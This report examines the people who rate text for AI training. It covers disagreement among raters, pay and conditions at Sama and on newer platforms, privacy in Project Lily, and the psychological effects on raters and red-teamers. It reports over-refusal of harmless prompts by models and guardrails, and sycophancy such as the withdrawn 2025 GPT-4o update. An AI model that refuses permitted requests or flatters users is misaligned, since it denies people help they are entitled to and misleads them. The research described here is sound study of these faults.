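Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited more widely for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, with 1,500 participants born in 75 countries. Participants chose what to talk about, though for some conversations the researchers asked them to pick something controversial in their own community. Up to four of the study's 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers gave no guidelines on what a good answer was, because they wanted to learn what people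 thought without guidance.

Before the conversations, participants rated how important various qualities were in a model. They largely agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. They disagreed about whether a model should reflect their values. The average score was 54, and the answers spread widely on both sides.

PRISM's participants are still not representative of the world's population. They all spoke English and were disproportionately white, Western and educated. They also chose their own topics, so a difference between two countries' ratings may come partly from what people there chose to discuss.

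### Does it matter who trains the model?

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether differences between raters persist after training. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated replies to questions related to gender. The replies came from a model without safety training, so some were nasty. Men rated the replies 18 per cent less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44 per cent more emotionally aware than white participants did, and conservatives rated them 27 per cent more emotionally aware than liberals did.

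The researchers then used DPO to train seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on ratings from one group at a time. Models trained on women's ratings wrote less toxic replies than those trained on men's, but their toxicity scores differed by only 0.035. Models scored slightly higher for emotional awareness when trained on liberals' ratings rather than conservatives', and on white participants' ratings rather than Black participants'.

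Different ways of combining the ratings had larger effects:

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating, including conflicting ones | −0.242 |
| The average for each reply | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| The first rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Majority voting was hardly better than asking one person. Keeping every rating may have worked better partly because it provided more training examples, about three per reply. Unanimous ratings probably did so badly because there were few of them, as raters agreed completely on only about 15 per cent of the replies. But averaging leaves one rating per reply, much as majority voting does, and it worked almost as well as keeping everything. If three people rate a reply's toxicity as 1, 1 and 5, the majority's rating is 1, while the average rounds to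 2 and so partly reflects the third person's higher rating.

The comparison between groups is weakened by the use of a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to score the trained models' replies. It agreed with human experts 85 per cent of the time, but groups disagree about what emotional awareness is, so the scores partly depend on whose idea of it GPT-4o-mini has learned. A lower score for models trained on Black participants' ratings may only reflect that GPT-4o-mini's judgements are closer to those of white participants.

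Members of the same group also disagree considerably. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity within each group on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, and every group scored between 0.33 and 0.44. If a developer hired one woman and one man to represent their sexes, the ratings would mostly reflect those two people's individual views.

Other research also suggests that demographic groups should not be treated as blocs. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) collected about 23,000 judgements on how to act in various scenarios, and found that people of different nationalities, ages and genders were about equally likely to favour actions that showed a given trait. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) cites earlier studies that found no relevant link between ratings and raters' backgrounds. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) looked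 for groups of raters whose labels resembled those of language models, and on one dataset different models most resembled different groups. How much raters' backgrounds matter probably depends on the subject. People's experience of racism differs greatly by race, so it is unsurprising that race and beliefs about it predict ratings of racist posts better than they predict choices about everyday conduct.

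### Refusing too much and agreeing too readily

Some faults in a model, such as over-refusal, come from habits that most raters share. A rater who sees a request that looks dangerous can easily reward a refusal, since a refusal never contains anything harmful and the person who needed the answer isn't there to complain. In 2023, Paul Röttger and colleagues built XSTest, a test for over-refusal with 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Meta's Llama 2, with the instructions Meta originally supplied, refused 38 per cent of them outright.

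Newer guardrails make similar mistakes, judging by the two students who checked their verdicts in the audit by Stranisci and colleagues. A chatbot's own refusals may be rarer, but a user whose question is blocked will hardly notice whether the guardrail or the chatbot blocked it. The audit also suggests a remedy. The researchers asked the students what harm could come from keeping a text and what harm could come from removing it. Raters who are asked only "is this harmful?" cannot record the harm of removing a text. Asking about both may have encouraged the students to keep more texts, but it at least made them consider both harms.

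The other fault is sycophancy, in which a model tells people what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic found that, in existing preference data, agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply a rater would choose. People sometimes preferred a well-written reply that endorsed their mistake to a correct one.

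RLHF can turn raters' slight preference for agreeable replies into a strong tendency in the model, even if no rater wants a model that flatters. Suppose that raters choose the agreeable reply 55 times out of 100, and that the model initially writes agreeable and frank replies equally often. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the ideal result of RLHF is a model that writes the agreeable reply 88 per cent of the time.

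In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened an existing signal that had limited sycophancy. These ratings came from the public, so choosing hired raters more carefully would not have prevented the problem.

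Asking people what they want may not prevent it either, because someone can sincerely ask for honesty and still give a high score to praise. Kirk and colleagues found that the qualities participants called important beforehand were only weakly related to those they credited in the replies they chose, though differences between the tasks may explain some of this.

Sycophancy is also hard to detect by comparing raters. *BA-DPO* (2026) offers a way to estimate each rater's biases and correct for them in preference training, but the ratings reveal these biases only up to a common offset. A developer can tell from the ratings that one rater likes agreement more than another does, but needs an outside standard, such as questions with known answers, to measure how much all of them like it.

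### Do hurried or numbed raters label worse?

Raters who work fast, or who have read threats all week, might label less accurately. The evidence for the effect of speed is indirect. Perrigo reports that Sama's raters earned commission for speed as well as accuracy. Workers described rates of up to 250 passages in nine hours, though Sama put the number at 70. At 250, a rater had just over two minutes per passage, which is too little time to read 1,000 words carefully and weigh a question of consent, and passages could be longer than that. How often this produced wrong labels is unknown, and Sama employed senior raters to check the others' work.

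Aroyo and colleagues dropped 19 of their 123 participants for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously quickly or giving every conversation the same label. Careless rating is therefore common enough to matter, even in a study without such quotas. But the researchers treated speed as a sign of carelessness, so the figure isn't evidence that hurrying causes mistakes. A rater who honestly thought every conversation was safe would also look careless, because they would give them all the same label.

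Fatigue could plausibly affect the ratings too. Kirk and colleagues told their models to answer in 50 words or fewer, partly as a precaution against tiring participants, but they did not measure the limit's effect on the ratings.

Harmful text may numb raters so that they gradually stop noticing milder abuse, but this is still a conjecture. Distressed raters might instead start to see threats in harmless text. A developer could test this fairly cheaply by putting the same passages in a rater's queue in the first week and the tenth and comparing the labels. The test would need a control group that read harmless text in between, because raters also get better with practice.

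### One standard or many opinions

The simplest argument for a single written standard is that a chatbot has to answer a request somehow. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, sets out red lines that apply wherever the models are used, including a ban on facilitating acts of violence. It also has rules for reconciling conflicting instructions. Outsiders can read such a document and object to it, which they can't do with a thousand raters' private opinions. A standard also protects people from raters' prejudices, whereas preserving every vote includes preserving the votes of raters who see nothing racist in a racist post.

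However, a written standard still reflects somebody's opinion, so a text that is safe under one standard may be unsafe under another. Stranisci and colleagues compared three guardrails of about the same size: Llama Guard, which follows categories based on Meta's usage policy, and MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, which use other lists of harms. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard scored 0.60 with each other, but Llama Guard scored only 0.34 and 0.30 with them. Among sentences that none of the audit's pretraining filters had flagged, more than two thirds of Llama Guard's flags were for intellectual property or privacy, while three quarters of MD-Judge's were for toxicity and the portrayal of groups.

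The people who write a standard may also fail to notice harms they have never suffered. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, describe earlier research in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. For their own study, they recruited 20 people from South Korea's regional universities, whose graduates many Koreans regard as inferior. Outsiders may overlook this prejudice because it is easily mistaken for a fair judgement of merit. The participants used their experience of discrimination to find ways to expose the bias in language models.

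The two approaches can be combined, because a written standard can specify how to treat a split vote. A developer might block a text if a fifth of raters see a threat in it, but require a clear majority before blocking a rude word. The note telling a neighbour to live among "your own people" would then get a second look, while a harmless tweet in African American English would have a better chance of staying up. Someone still has to choose the thresholds and decide whether dissenting raters have noticed a harm or are merely prejudiced. *BA-DPO* treats that decision as an ethical choice that should involve the people it affects.

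Keeping votes separate also reduces raters' privacy. The developer needs a record of each person's judgements, and a method like BA-DPO also produces an estimate of each person's biases. *BA-DPO* recommends treating both as personal data.

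## Who does this work, and on what terms?

Developers usually get raters through an outsourcing firm or an online platform. Kenyans who labelled descriptions of child abuse for OpenAI in 2021 and 2022 say they took home $2 an hour or less. Former investment bankers have earned about $150 an hour for writing exercises in finance. The work can end suddenly at either level of pay. Secrecy agreements stop many raters from talking about the work, so outsiders know about it mostly from leaked documents, anonymous interviews and small surveys.

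### OpenAI's contracts with Sama

The best-documented case is still OpenAI's use of Sama, the outsourcing firm whose raters labelled text for OpenAI's safety classifier. Perrigo read hundreds of pages of the companies' internal documents, including payslips, and interviewed four of the raters. Sama is based in San Francisco and employs people in Kenya, Uganda and India to label data for clients such as Google, Meta and Microsoft. It markets itself as an "ethical AI" company and says it has helped lift more than 50,000 people out of poverty.

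OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total. Starting that November, it sent Sama tens of thousands of passages, some of which described child sexual abuse, torture or suicide in graphic detail. Around three dozen raters in Kenya worked in three teams, which dealt with sexual abuse, hate speech and violence.

OpenAI confirmed that the Kenyan raters' labels helped it remove toxic text from training data and build a toxicity detector, which it later put into ChatGPT. These raters did not compare the chatbot's replies. A separate group of contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI, did that work for InstructGPT.

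OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. Most of the raters were junior staff called agents, whose basic salary was 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month. They also got a monthly bonus of about $70 because the text was so explicit. An agent took home at least $1.32 an hour after tax, and up to $1.44 by exceeding every target. The quality analysts who checked agents' work could take home up to $2. Sama told Perrigo that pay ranged from $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax, but would not say which jobs paid near the top.

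Agents took home less than the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi, which was $1.52 an hour at the time, though the comparison is unfair to Sama if that figure is before tax. On the raters' figures, between 11 and 16 per cent of what OpenAI paid went to the raters. Sama said that the $12.50 also had to cover infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders. These are real costs, but because take-home pay was such a small share of the price, doubling it for an agent on $1.44 would have raised OpenAI's hourly cost by only about 12 per cent, leaving taxes aside.

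Raters and managers also disagreed about the pace of work. The table shows what the figures from three raters and from Sama imply for an agent who earns $1.32 an hour and works a nine-hour shift without breaks.

| Source of the figure | Passages per shift | Minutes per passage | Take-home pay per passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters, lower figure | 150 | 3.6 | 8 cents |
| Raters, higher figure | 250 | 2.2 | 5 cents |
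| Sama | 70 | 7.7 | 17 cents |

The passages ranged from about 100 words to well over 1,000, and their average length is unknown. If they averaged 500 words, an adult reading at a typical 240 words a minute would need about eight hours and 40 minutes to read 250 of them, almost the whole shift. The higher quota is therefore believable for short posts but not for long stories.

OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for the raters' pay and mental health provision. It had understood that raters could opt out of any work without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure to explicit text.

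### How the contracts ended

In February 2022 Sama began a pilot project, apparently unrelated to ChatGPT, to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI. Sama delivered 1,400 images, for which OpenAI paid $787.50, or about 56 cents each. A billing document listed some of them under "C4", OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse, and others under codes for material such as rape, bestiality and graphic deaths. Some of the images were illegal under American law. Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI within weeks, eight months before the contracts were due to end.

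The companies gave different accounts of what went wrong. According to Sama, the agreement did not mention illegal content, and OpenAI asked for it only in "additional instructions" after work had begun. Sama said that its East African team objected immediately and that the company later dismissed the employees who had accepted the request without proper vetting. OpenAI called the episode a miscommunication and said it had never wanted images in the C4 category. It said it did not open the images after learning of the problem, so it could not confirm whether any showed child abuse.

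On 14 February, TIME published an investigation into Sama's treatment of content moderators who worked for Facebook. Three days later, Sama's chief executive told senior staff that the firm would wind down the OpenAI work. Four employees said managers told them that the article had prompted this decision. The bad publicity and the illegal images could both have contributed.

Sama delivered its last labels in March. It moved most of the raters to other projects that did not pay the bonus for explicit text, which had made up more than a quarter of an agent's pay before commission. The rest lost their jobs. One rater recalled telling managers that "for us, it was a way to provide for our families". In January 2023 Sama announced that it would end all content moderation and language work, including a $3.9 million contract with Facebook that supported about 200 jobs in Nairobi.

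### Developers, middlemen and raters

OpenAI's arrangement with Sama is typical of how developers buy this work. The developer supplies the text and the guidelines, and an intermediary recruits, pays and supervises the raters. The intermediary may be an outsourcing firm like Sama, whose employees work in an office, or a platform, where people sign up individually and work from home.

Scale AI, whose customers include OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, runs its own platforms. One of them, Outlier, opened in 2023 and pays people by the hour to label data, write test prompts and grade the accuracy and grammar of a model's output, according to Nieman Lab. Some of the journalists who joined Outlier had more than ten years' experience and had not known such work existed. Another Scale AI platform, Remotasks, pays by the task. Some developers also employ raters directly, as xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot,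 has done with its "AI tutors".

An intermediary makes it harder to tell who is responsible for bad conditions. OpenAI decided what Sama's raters would read and agreed the price, but Sama set their wages and managed their shifts. OpenAI could truthfully deny having set a quota even if the raters had one. Former Sama workers told CBS News that the firm pushed them to work faster than its clients required, which Sama denies. One of them said the reward for working fast was a bottle of soda and two pieces of fried chicken. Workers who finished a six-month contract in three months could lose the pay for the other three.

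Kenyans still do a great deal of this work. 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* reports that many earn only a few dollars a day. Almost everyone its reporter spoke to in Nairobi had worked as a data labeller or content moderator, or knew somebody who had. One of them, Michael Geoffrey Asia, spent eight hours a day labelling pornography frame by frame. He then started a second job posing as AI companions, exchanging sexual messages with customers under personas that software assigned him. That second job is not rating, but many raters also take whatever other online work they can find.

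### Raters in the United States

American raters earn much more than Kenyan raters, though many still struggle financially. The best figures come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Alphabet branch of the Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity. It draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and 15 in-depth interviews. The median wage was $15 an hour, about twice the federal minimum, and the median week had 29 paid hours. Over a full year, this comes to $22,620.

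Two thirds of the respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26 per cent spent more than eight. Only 30 per cent said they were paid when no tasks were available. Someone with the median wage and hours who also waits eight hours a week without pay earns $11.76 an hour once the waiting is counted. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, mainly food aid and Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. Only 23 per cent had health insurance from their employer.

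The survey also raises doubts about the quality of the ratings. More than half of the raters who get an estimated time for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Of all respondents, 87 per cent said they regularly received tasks they had not had enough training for.

A sample of 160 is small for such a large workforce, and people with complaints may have been more willing to answer a union's questions. The respondents also did many kinds of data work, so the figures don't show what raters earn for reading harmful text. The survey concludes that American workers face conditions similar to those in poorer countries. That seems right for unpaid waiting and poor training, but less so for wages. The American median is about ten times what Sama's agents took home, although the cost of living is also much higher and the American figure may be before tax.

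Google's search and AI products rely on raters in the United States, many supplied by outsourcing firms such as GlobalLogic. Kirn Gill, who rates Google's search results, told the survey's interviewers that people doing this work were treated as "little more than employee ID numbers".

### Specialists on $50 to $150 an hour

As models have improved, developers have needed more raters with professional knowledge. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes platforms such as Mercor, Surge and Micro1 that recruit programmers, lawyers, bankers and journalists for companies including OpenAI and Meta. These raters' pay can be $150 an hour or more. Some have full-time jobs and rate in the evenings, while others have lost their jobs or have finished advanced degrees and can't find work.

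In OpenAI's Project Mercury, more than 100 former investment bankers earned about $150 an hour, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Taps 100+ Ex-Bankers for 'Project Mercury' to Train AI*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. They wrote prompts, built financial models of mergers and stock market flotations, and improved the AI's attempts. Applicants had a 20-minute interview with a chatbot and took tests on financial statements and modelling.

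Another OpenAI project, Stagecraft, covers a much wider range of occupations, from animal husbandry to flying airliners. Its freelancers earn $50 an hour or more through the start-up Handshake AI, according to Business Insider, as quoted in beSpacific's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT*. Digital Today reports that there are 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers. Each invents a person with a job like their own and writes a request that this person might send to a colleague, with the goals, the reference material and the finished work that the colleague should deliver.

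| Raters | Work | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Sama agents, 2021–22 | Labelling abuse, hate speech and violence | $1.32–1.44 after tax |
| Sama quality analysts, 2021–22 | Checking those labels | Up to $2 after tax |
| American data workers surveyed | Various | $15 (median) |
| Project Stagecraft | Writing realistic tasks from many occupations | $50 or more |
| Project Mercury | Financial modelling | About $150 |

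These rates depend far more on a rater's qualifications and location than on how unpleasant the text is. The lowest-paid people in the table read the most unpleasant text. If a Sama agent worked 20 nine-hour shifts a month, the bonus for explicit material came to about 39 cents an hour. Raters who classify violent passages are in a weak position to demand more because many people can do the work, whereas a developer can't easily replace an experienced banker.

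### Project Lily

Much ordinary rating work now involves real conversations. Cox (September 2026) revealed in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT users' prompts and rate possible replies. He had seen the project's instructions, its rating system, messages between staff and some of the prompts.

A contractor picks a task from a dashboard, reads the user's prompt and sometimes a whole conversation, and summarises what the user seems to want. The contractor then rates and criticises several replies from ChatGPT. The instructions ask for replies that are helpful, accurate and "appropriately warm". Raters also have to mark down replies that flatter the user or make the chatbot sound like a person. This is a response to the sycophancy that OpenAI had to correct in 2025, which training on users' ratings had partly caused.

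Project Lily is separate from OpenAI's safety reviews of users who may be planning to hurt somebody. Its contractors must escalate any task that raises a safety concern or contains personal information. This rule should move the most alarming conversations to other staff, but only after a contractor has read enough to notice the problem.

Contractors do not see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of what the user has asked ChatGPT before, which may include roughly where the user lives. OpenAI uses a program to remove personal information from the text, but acknowledges that the program can miss some. Some users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they wrote to itself, so they evidently did not expect anyone else to read it.

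OpenAI did not answer when Cox asked where it tells users about human readers, and pointed to a help page only after he published. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that Anthropic also uses human reviewers, but only for users who have switched on the relevant setting, and that Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats. Constantin argues that removing usernames does not settle OpenAI's obligations in Europe. The EU's highest court ruled in 2025 that a company's duty to inform people applies when it collects their data, whether or not a later recipient could identify them.

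Meta's contractors had described a similar job a year earlier. In *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users' Personal Data, Including Selfies*, Shibu (2025) reports on four people, some hired through Outlier, who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbot. They said they repeatedly saw personal data, including phone numbers and email addresses, and two had seen selfies. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it limits the personal information contractors see, but that those working on personalisation may see some under the company's privacy policy.

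### Secrecy and unexpected tasks

Raters often have little freedom to discuss what they read. Cox's sources stayed anonymous because they were not allowed to speak to the press. The four Sama employees who spoke to Perrigo stayed anonymous because they feared for their livelihoods. In Kenya, the Data Labelers Association, which Asia helps to run, wants an end to the strictest non-disclosure agreements.

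Developers have legitimate reasons for some of this secrecy. Users' conversations are private, and a published list of successful attacks on a model would help people who want to misuse it. But a rater can keep both confidential and still disclose the pay, the hours and the name of the client. OpenAI does not disclose which outsourcing firms it uses, and clients sometimes want the firms to keep the relationship secret too. After TIME's first article on Sama, a Lufthansa subsidiary had the firm delete evidence of their business relationship from its website.

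Secrecy also limits what outsiders can conclude. A journalist can usually find only a few raters who will talk, and those with a grievance have more reason to take the risk. Internal documents help correct for this bias. Perrigo's figures for what Sama paid raters are strong evidence because he could check the raters' accounts against payslips and contracts, but the figures for quotas rest on three people's statements, which Sama denies.

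Some raters don't know what the job involves when they accept it. In 2024 a recruiter offered Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer in Texas, a job as a "writing analyst". According to an account reproduced in Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, Sawyer expected to write, but found on her first day that her job was to rate and moderate AI-generated text, including summaries by Google's Gemini. Vague job titles help a developer keep a project secret, but they also prevent applicants from deciding in advance whether they want to read such text.

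If Sama's account is right, its staff had a similar experience with the image pilot, because the request for illegal categories arrived after the work had begun. Scale AI says it warns workers before a disturbing task, but such a warning comes too late for people who have already given up another job to take this one.

### How raters lose their work

A rater on a platform can lose work without being formally dismissed. Former Remotasks workers told CBS News they sometimes went unpaid. One of them, Ephantus Kanyugi, said the platform would close a worker's account the day before payday and cite a policy violation. If that is true, the worker loses money already earned as well as future tasks.

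Contractors on OpenAI's projects can be removed for using AI to do their rating. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) obtained documents that put the number of contractors on some of these projects at more than 10,000. Other contractors check the raters' work for signs of AI, such as repeated words, too many dashes or suspiciously fast completion. Mercor, which hires some of the raters, says that its contracts forbid using language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

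OpenAI has a good reason for the rule, because it is paying for human judgement and would otherwise train its models on the output of other models. Enforcing the rule fairly is harder. Reviewers must judge the overall pattern of a person's work and may not use automatic AI detectors, which are unreliable according to the instructions. Speed, which earned Sama's raters a commission, can look like evidence of cheating on these projects. Reviewers may not tell a suspected rater what made them suspicious, since that would help cheats to hide, so an honest rater who writes quickly or often uses dashes will struggle to answer the accusation.

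One contractor who admitted using AI told Cox of feeling "no joy in the work". Another, who had trained models for several companies, described choosing replies at random or deliberately picking the worst one, but doubted that this made much difference. That doubt is reasonable. If careful raters choose the better of two replies 80 per cent of the time, and one rater in a hundred deliberately reverses those choices, the better reply is still chosen 79.4 per cent of the time. Many more raters would have to do this before it noticeably changed what a model learned from such comparisons.

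Many workers can lose their jobs at once when a single client leaves. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Sama issued redundancy notices on 16 April, after Meta ended a contract that had supported a large part of the Nairobi operation. Sama said it had tried to keep the work and was supporting affected employees. A Sama vice-president said changes in clients' programmes were standard in the industry.

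In 2023, Sama announced that it would drop language work and content moderation to focus on images for computer vision, so most of the people who lost their jobs in 2026 were probably not reading harmful text. Jobs at the firm remained insecure even after it gave up the most distressing work, because it still depended heavily on a few large clients.

### Why people take the work

The Sama raters who objected to losing the OpenAI project wanted the money, though they still found the text distressing. All four raters whom Perrigo interviewed said that the text had scarred them mentally. For somebody with few alternatives, a distressing job with a bonus can be better than a less distressing job without one, or no job at all. This is the strongest argument against simply cancelling such contracts when a newspaper exposes them. Sama's decision ended its raters' exposure to the text but left them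 with lower wages or no job.

The agents' willingness to do the work does not show that its terms were fair, because people with little choice will accept poor terms. OpenAI could have doubled the agents' pay for a small increase in its costs. One outsourcing firm could do little alone, since a firm that charged more might have lost the contract to a cheaper rival, but a large client could have made higher pay a condition of the contract.

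Besides pay, workers in the American survey valued flexible and accessible work, which matters to people who need to fit a job around an illness, a child or another job. But raters who can choose when to work may find no tasks available at that time, and those who depend on the income cannot easily turn down an unpleasant task after waiting for work.

In the same survey, 52 per cent of raters believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36 per cent believed they were training it to replace their own.

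## What does reading harmful text do to raters?

Reading and writing harmful text distresses some raters, and a few say the effects have lasted. Nobody knows how many become ill, because no study has followed a large group of people who rate text for language models and compared them with similar workers. The closest evidence comes from interviews and a few small studies. Larger studies cover social-media moderators, who review users' posts, including photographs and videos. These studies find a lot of distress, but they can't separate the effects of the content from those of insecure, badly paid work.

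### PTSD, secondary traumatic stress and moral injury

Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is a psychiatric disorder that can follow an event such as a rape, a violent attack or a fatal accident. People with PTSD relive the event in unwanted memories or nightmares, avoid reminders of it, think worse of themselves or the world, and stay on edge. Most people who go through such an event do not develop PTSD.

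Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) explain in *I've Seen Enough* that DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, counts "repeated or extreme exposure to aversive details" of traumatic events as exposure to trauma. Exposure through electronic media counts only if it is part of the person's job. One of the manual's examples is a police officer who repeatedly encounters details of child abuse. A rater who reads accounts of child abuse all week could therefore qualify. It is less clear how the rule applies to invented text, such as a story or a model's reply, since the events never happened.

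Secondary traumatic stress refers to PTSD-like symptoms in people who deal with other people's trauma, such as social workers. Researchers usually measure it with questionnaires, and DSM-5 does not list it as a separate disorder.

Moral injury is lasting guilt or shame from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's moral beliefs. It is not a separate diagnosis, and it doesn't require fear. For example, a red-teamer who gets a model to write praise for a massacre has never been in danger, but may be ashamed of having done it well.

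### How text might cause harm

People can learn fear by watching what happens to others. Someone who sees television footage of a bad crash at a junction may start to avoid that junction. Gauthier and colleagues note that fear learned this way is less likely to cause lasting illness than direct danger. But moderators may review hundreds or thousands of items a day, far more than people encounter in most other jobs that involve other people's suffering.

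Some raters have intrusive memories of the material they see. The 166 moderators in Gauthier and colleagues' international sample reported an average of 13 intrusive memories of their work in the previous two weeks. Readers can also form mental images from text alone. One of Sama's raters told Perrigo that he had recurring visions after reading a graphic sexual passage. Some people may be more prone to this. Among the international moderators who had been through a traumatic event, those who habitually think in mental pictures had somewhat more PTSD symptoms, although a smaller American sample did not confirm the link.

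A third possibility is numbing, which may help people get through a shift but change them outside work. One of the 15 moderators in Africa interviewed for *Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026) said that seeing terrible things had become normal. Numbing can itself be upsetting. Pendse and colleagues cite Spence's interviews for *The psychological impacts of content moderation on content moderators* (2023), in which moderators wondered whether being able to do the work meant there was something wrong with them.

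Red-teamers may also feel guilty about playing an attacker. Pendse and colleagues argue for this mainly by analogy. American veterans who had killed someone in war had more PTSD symptoms than other veterans, even after researchers allowed for how much violence each had seen. Slaughterhouse workers also have raised rates of depression and anxiety. Red-teamers, by contrast, hurt nobody and know they are talking to a machine.

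Pendse and colleagues point to a 2006 virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment. Participants had to give electric shocks to a virtual woman whenever she got an answer wrong. They knew she wasn't real but still showed physical signs of stress. When she communicated only by text, the signs were weaker but still above the participants' resting levels. The experiment makes it plausible that mistreating a text-only character is stressful at the time, but it doesn't show that the stress lasts.

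### What raters and red-teamers report

The most direct evidence comes from the four Sama raters who told Perrigo that the work had scarred them, because they only read and labeled text. Their accounts are good evidence that text alone can cause serious distress, but they don't show how often it does, because the four were a small, self-selected part of the team. No published medical examination supports or contradicts their accounts.

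In *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or red-teamed AI systems, and interviewed 22. Nine of those surveyed did red-teaming, only four of them exclusively. One interviewee had to read white supremacist blogs, learn how people wrote there and teach the team that language. Zhang and colleagues found that the better people were at making a model produce harmful output, the worse they could feel about themselves. Another red-teamer liked working from a ready-made list of prompts because it was reassuring not to have invented them. That reassurance fits the idea that writing an attack adds to the distress of reading the result.

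Other participants described effects outside work. One could no longer watch television programmes or listen to podcasts about crimes against children. Another felt both hardened and hypersensitive. A third said that becoming hardened to harmful content could cloud people's judgement. This slightly supports the conjecture that numbed raters label less accurately, but nobody has checked it against their labels.

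The effects reported in the survey were milder on average than those described in the interviews. Respondents rated their sleep at 3.5 on a five-point scale, between fair and good. Nightmares, flashbacks and intrusive thoughts were rare, averaging 2.6 on a seven-point frequency scale. Pendse and colleagues say that red-teamers report nightmares and symptoms of PTSD, citing Zhang and colleagues and a newspaper essay by two red-teamers. Some red-teamers may well have these symptoms, but the survey provides no evidence that the symptoms are typical.

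The averages are also weak evidence about red-teamers, since most respondents were moderators or data labellers. The nine red-teamers dealt with harmful content for a median of 15 hours a week, while 61 per cent of all respondents did so for 30 to 40 hours. More than three quarters of the respondents were full-time employees, and all had access to professional support such as therapy, so raters on short contracts may fare worse.

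Kim and colleagues assessed 20 people before and after a 45-minute red-teaming session in which they tried to make chatbots express prejudice against South Korea's regional universities. All the participants had encountered this prejudice before. Their distress, which they rated from 0 to 100, rose on average by slightly more than the standard deviation of the individual changes (Cohen's *d* of 1.08), conventionally considered a large effect. Negative emotions rose almost as much. Participants also became more conscious of the stigma and thought less well of their group's standing, but their individual self-esteem and positive emotions did not change measurably.

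Five participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Their reactions included a pounding heart, shame and a feeling that their future might not turn out well. Yet 14 of the 20 said 45 minutes was too short and were disappointed to stop. Red-teaming gave participants a sense of agency, because they saw themselves as protecting others from a biased system. A person can evidently find the work both upsetting and worthwhile, so a rater's willingness to continue is poor evidence that the work is harmless.

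The study probably understates how the most vulnerable people react, because the researchers screened out seven applicants who showed signs of trauma-related hyperarousal. But it had no control group, so the cause of the distress is unclear. Participants might have been distressed by attacking a model, by reading insults about people like themselves, or partly by 45 minutes of hard mental work. The researchers took the second measurement straight after the task, so it can't show whether the distress lasted, though no participant reported sustained distress.

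Ganguli and colleagues, by contrast, concluded from surveys and informal feedback that the crowdworkers who red-teamed Anthropic's models enjoyed the task and did not experience significant negative emotions. The instructions warned workers about sensitive content and encouraged them to choose topics within their own risk tolerance.

The workers also spent little time on the task. About 50 of the 324 carried out roughly 80 per cent of the attacks, or around 620 each. Workers could finish at least ten conversations an hour, so even this group averaged at most about 62 hours each. The others averaged under three hours. Anyone who disliked the task could stop after five conversations, so the people who did most of it were probably those it bothered least. The result suggests that brief, voluntary red-teaming does most people little harm. It is much weaker evidence about Sama's raters, who read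 whatever passages arrived during nine-hour shifts.

### What studies of moderators found

There is more research on moderators than on raters, but still not much. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) notes that only a few very recent studies have tried to measure or improve reviewers' well-being, and that researchers disagree about what to measure.

For *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, Spence, Bifulco and colleagues (2024) recruited moderators for an anonymous online survey through professional networks and social media. The CORE-10, a set of ten questions about distress in the past week, scored from 0 to 40 in total, was completed by 188 moderators. Of these, 34.6 per cent had moderate-to-severe distress, and 53 per cent scored above the threshold that separates clinical from non-clinical groups. Pendse and colleagues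 cite the survey as finding moderate to severe distress in 93.1 per cent, but that figure appears to cover everyone outside the healthy range, which held 6.9 per cent, and so includes people with only low or mild distress.

Distressed moderators may have been more likely to answer such a survey. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, reduced this problem by surveying a single company, where 160 of about 200 moderators took part. A smaller share, 24.4 per cent, had moderate-to-severe distress. Self-selection may explain some of the difference, but the second group was also younger, mostly male and mostly in Asia.

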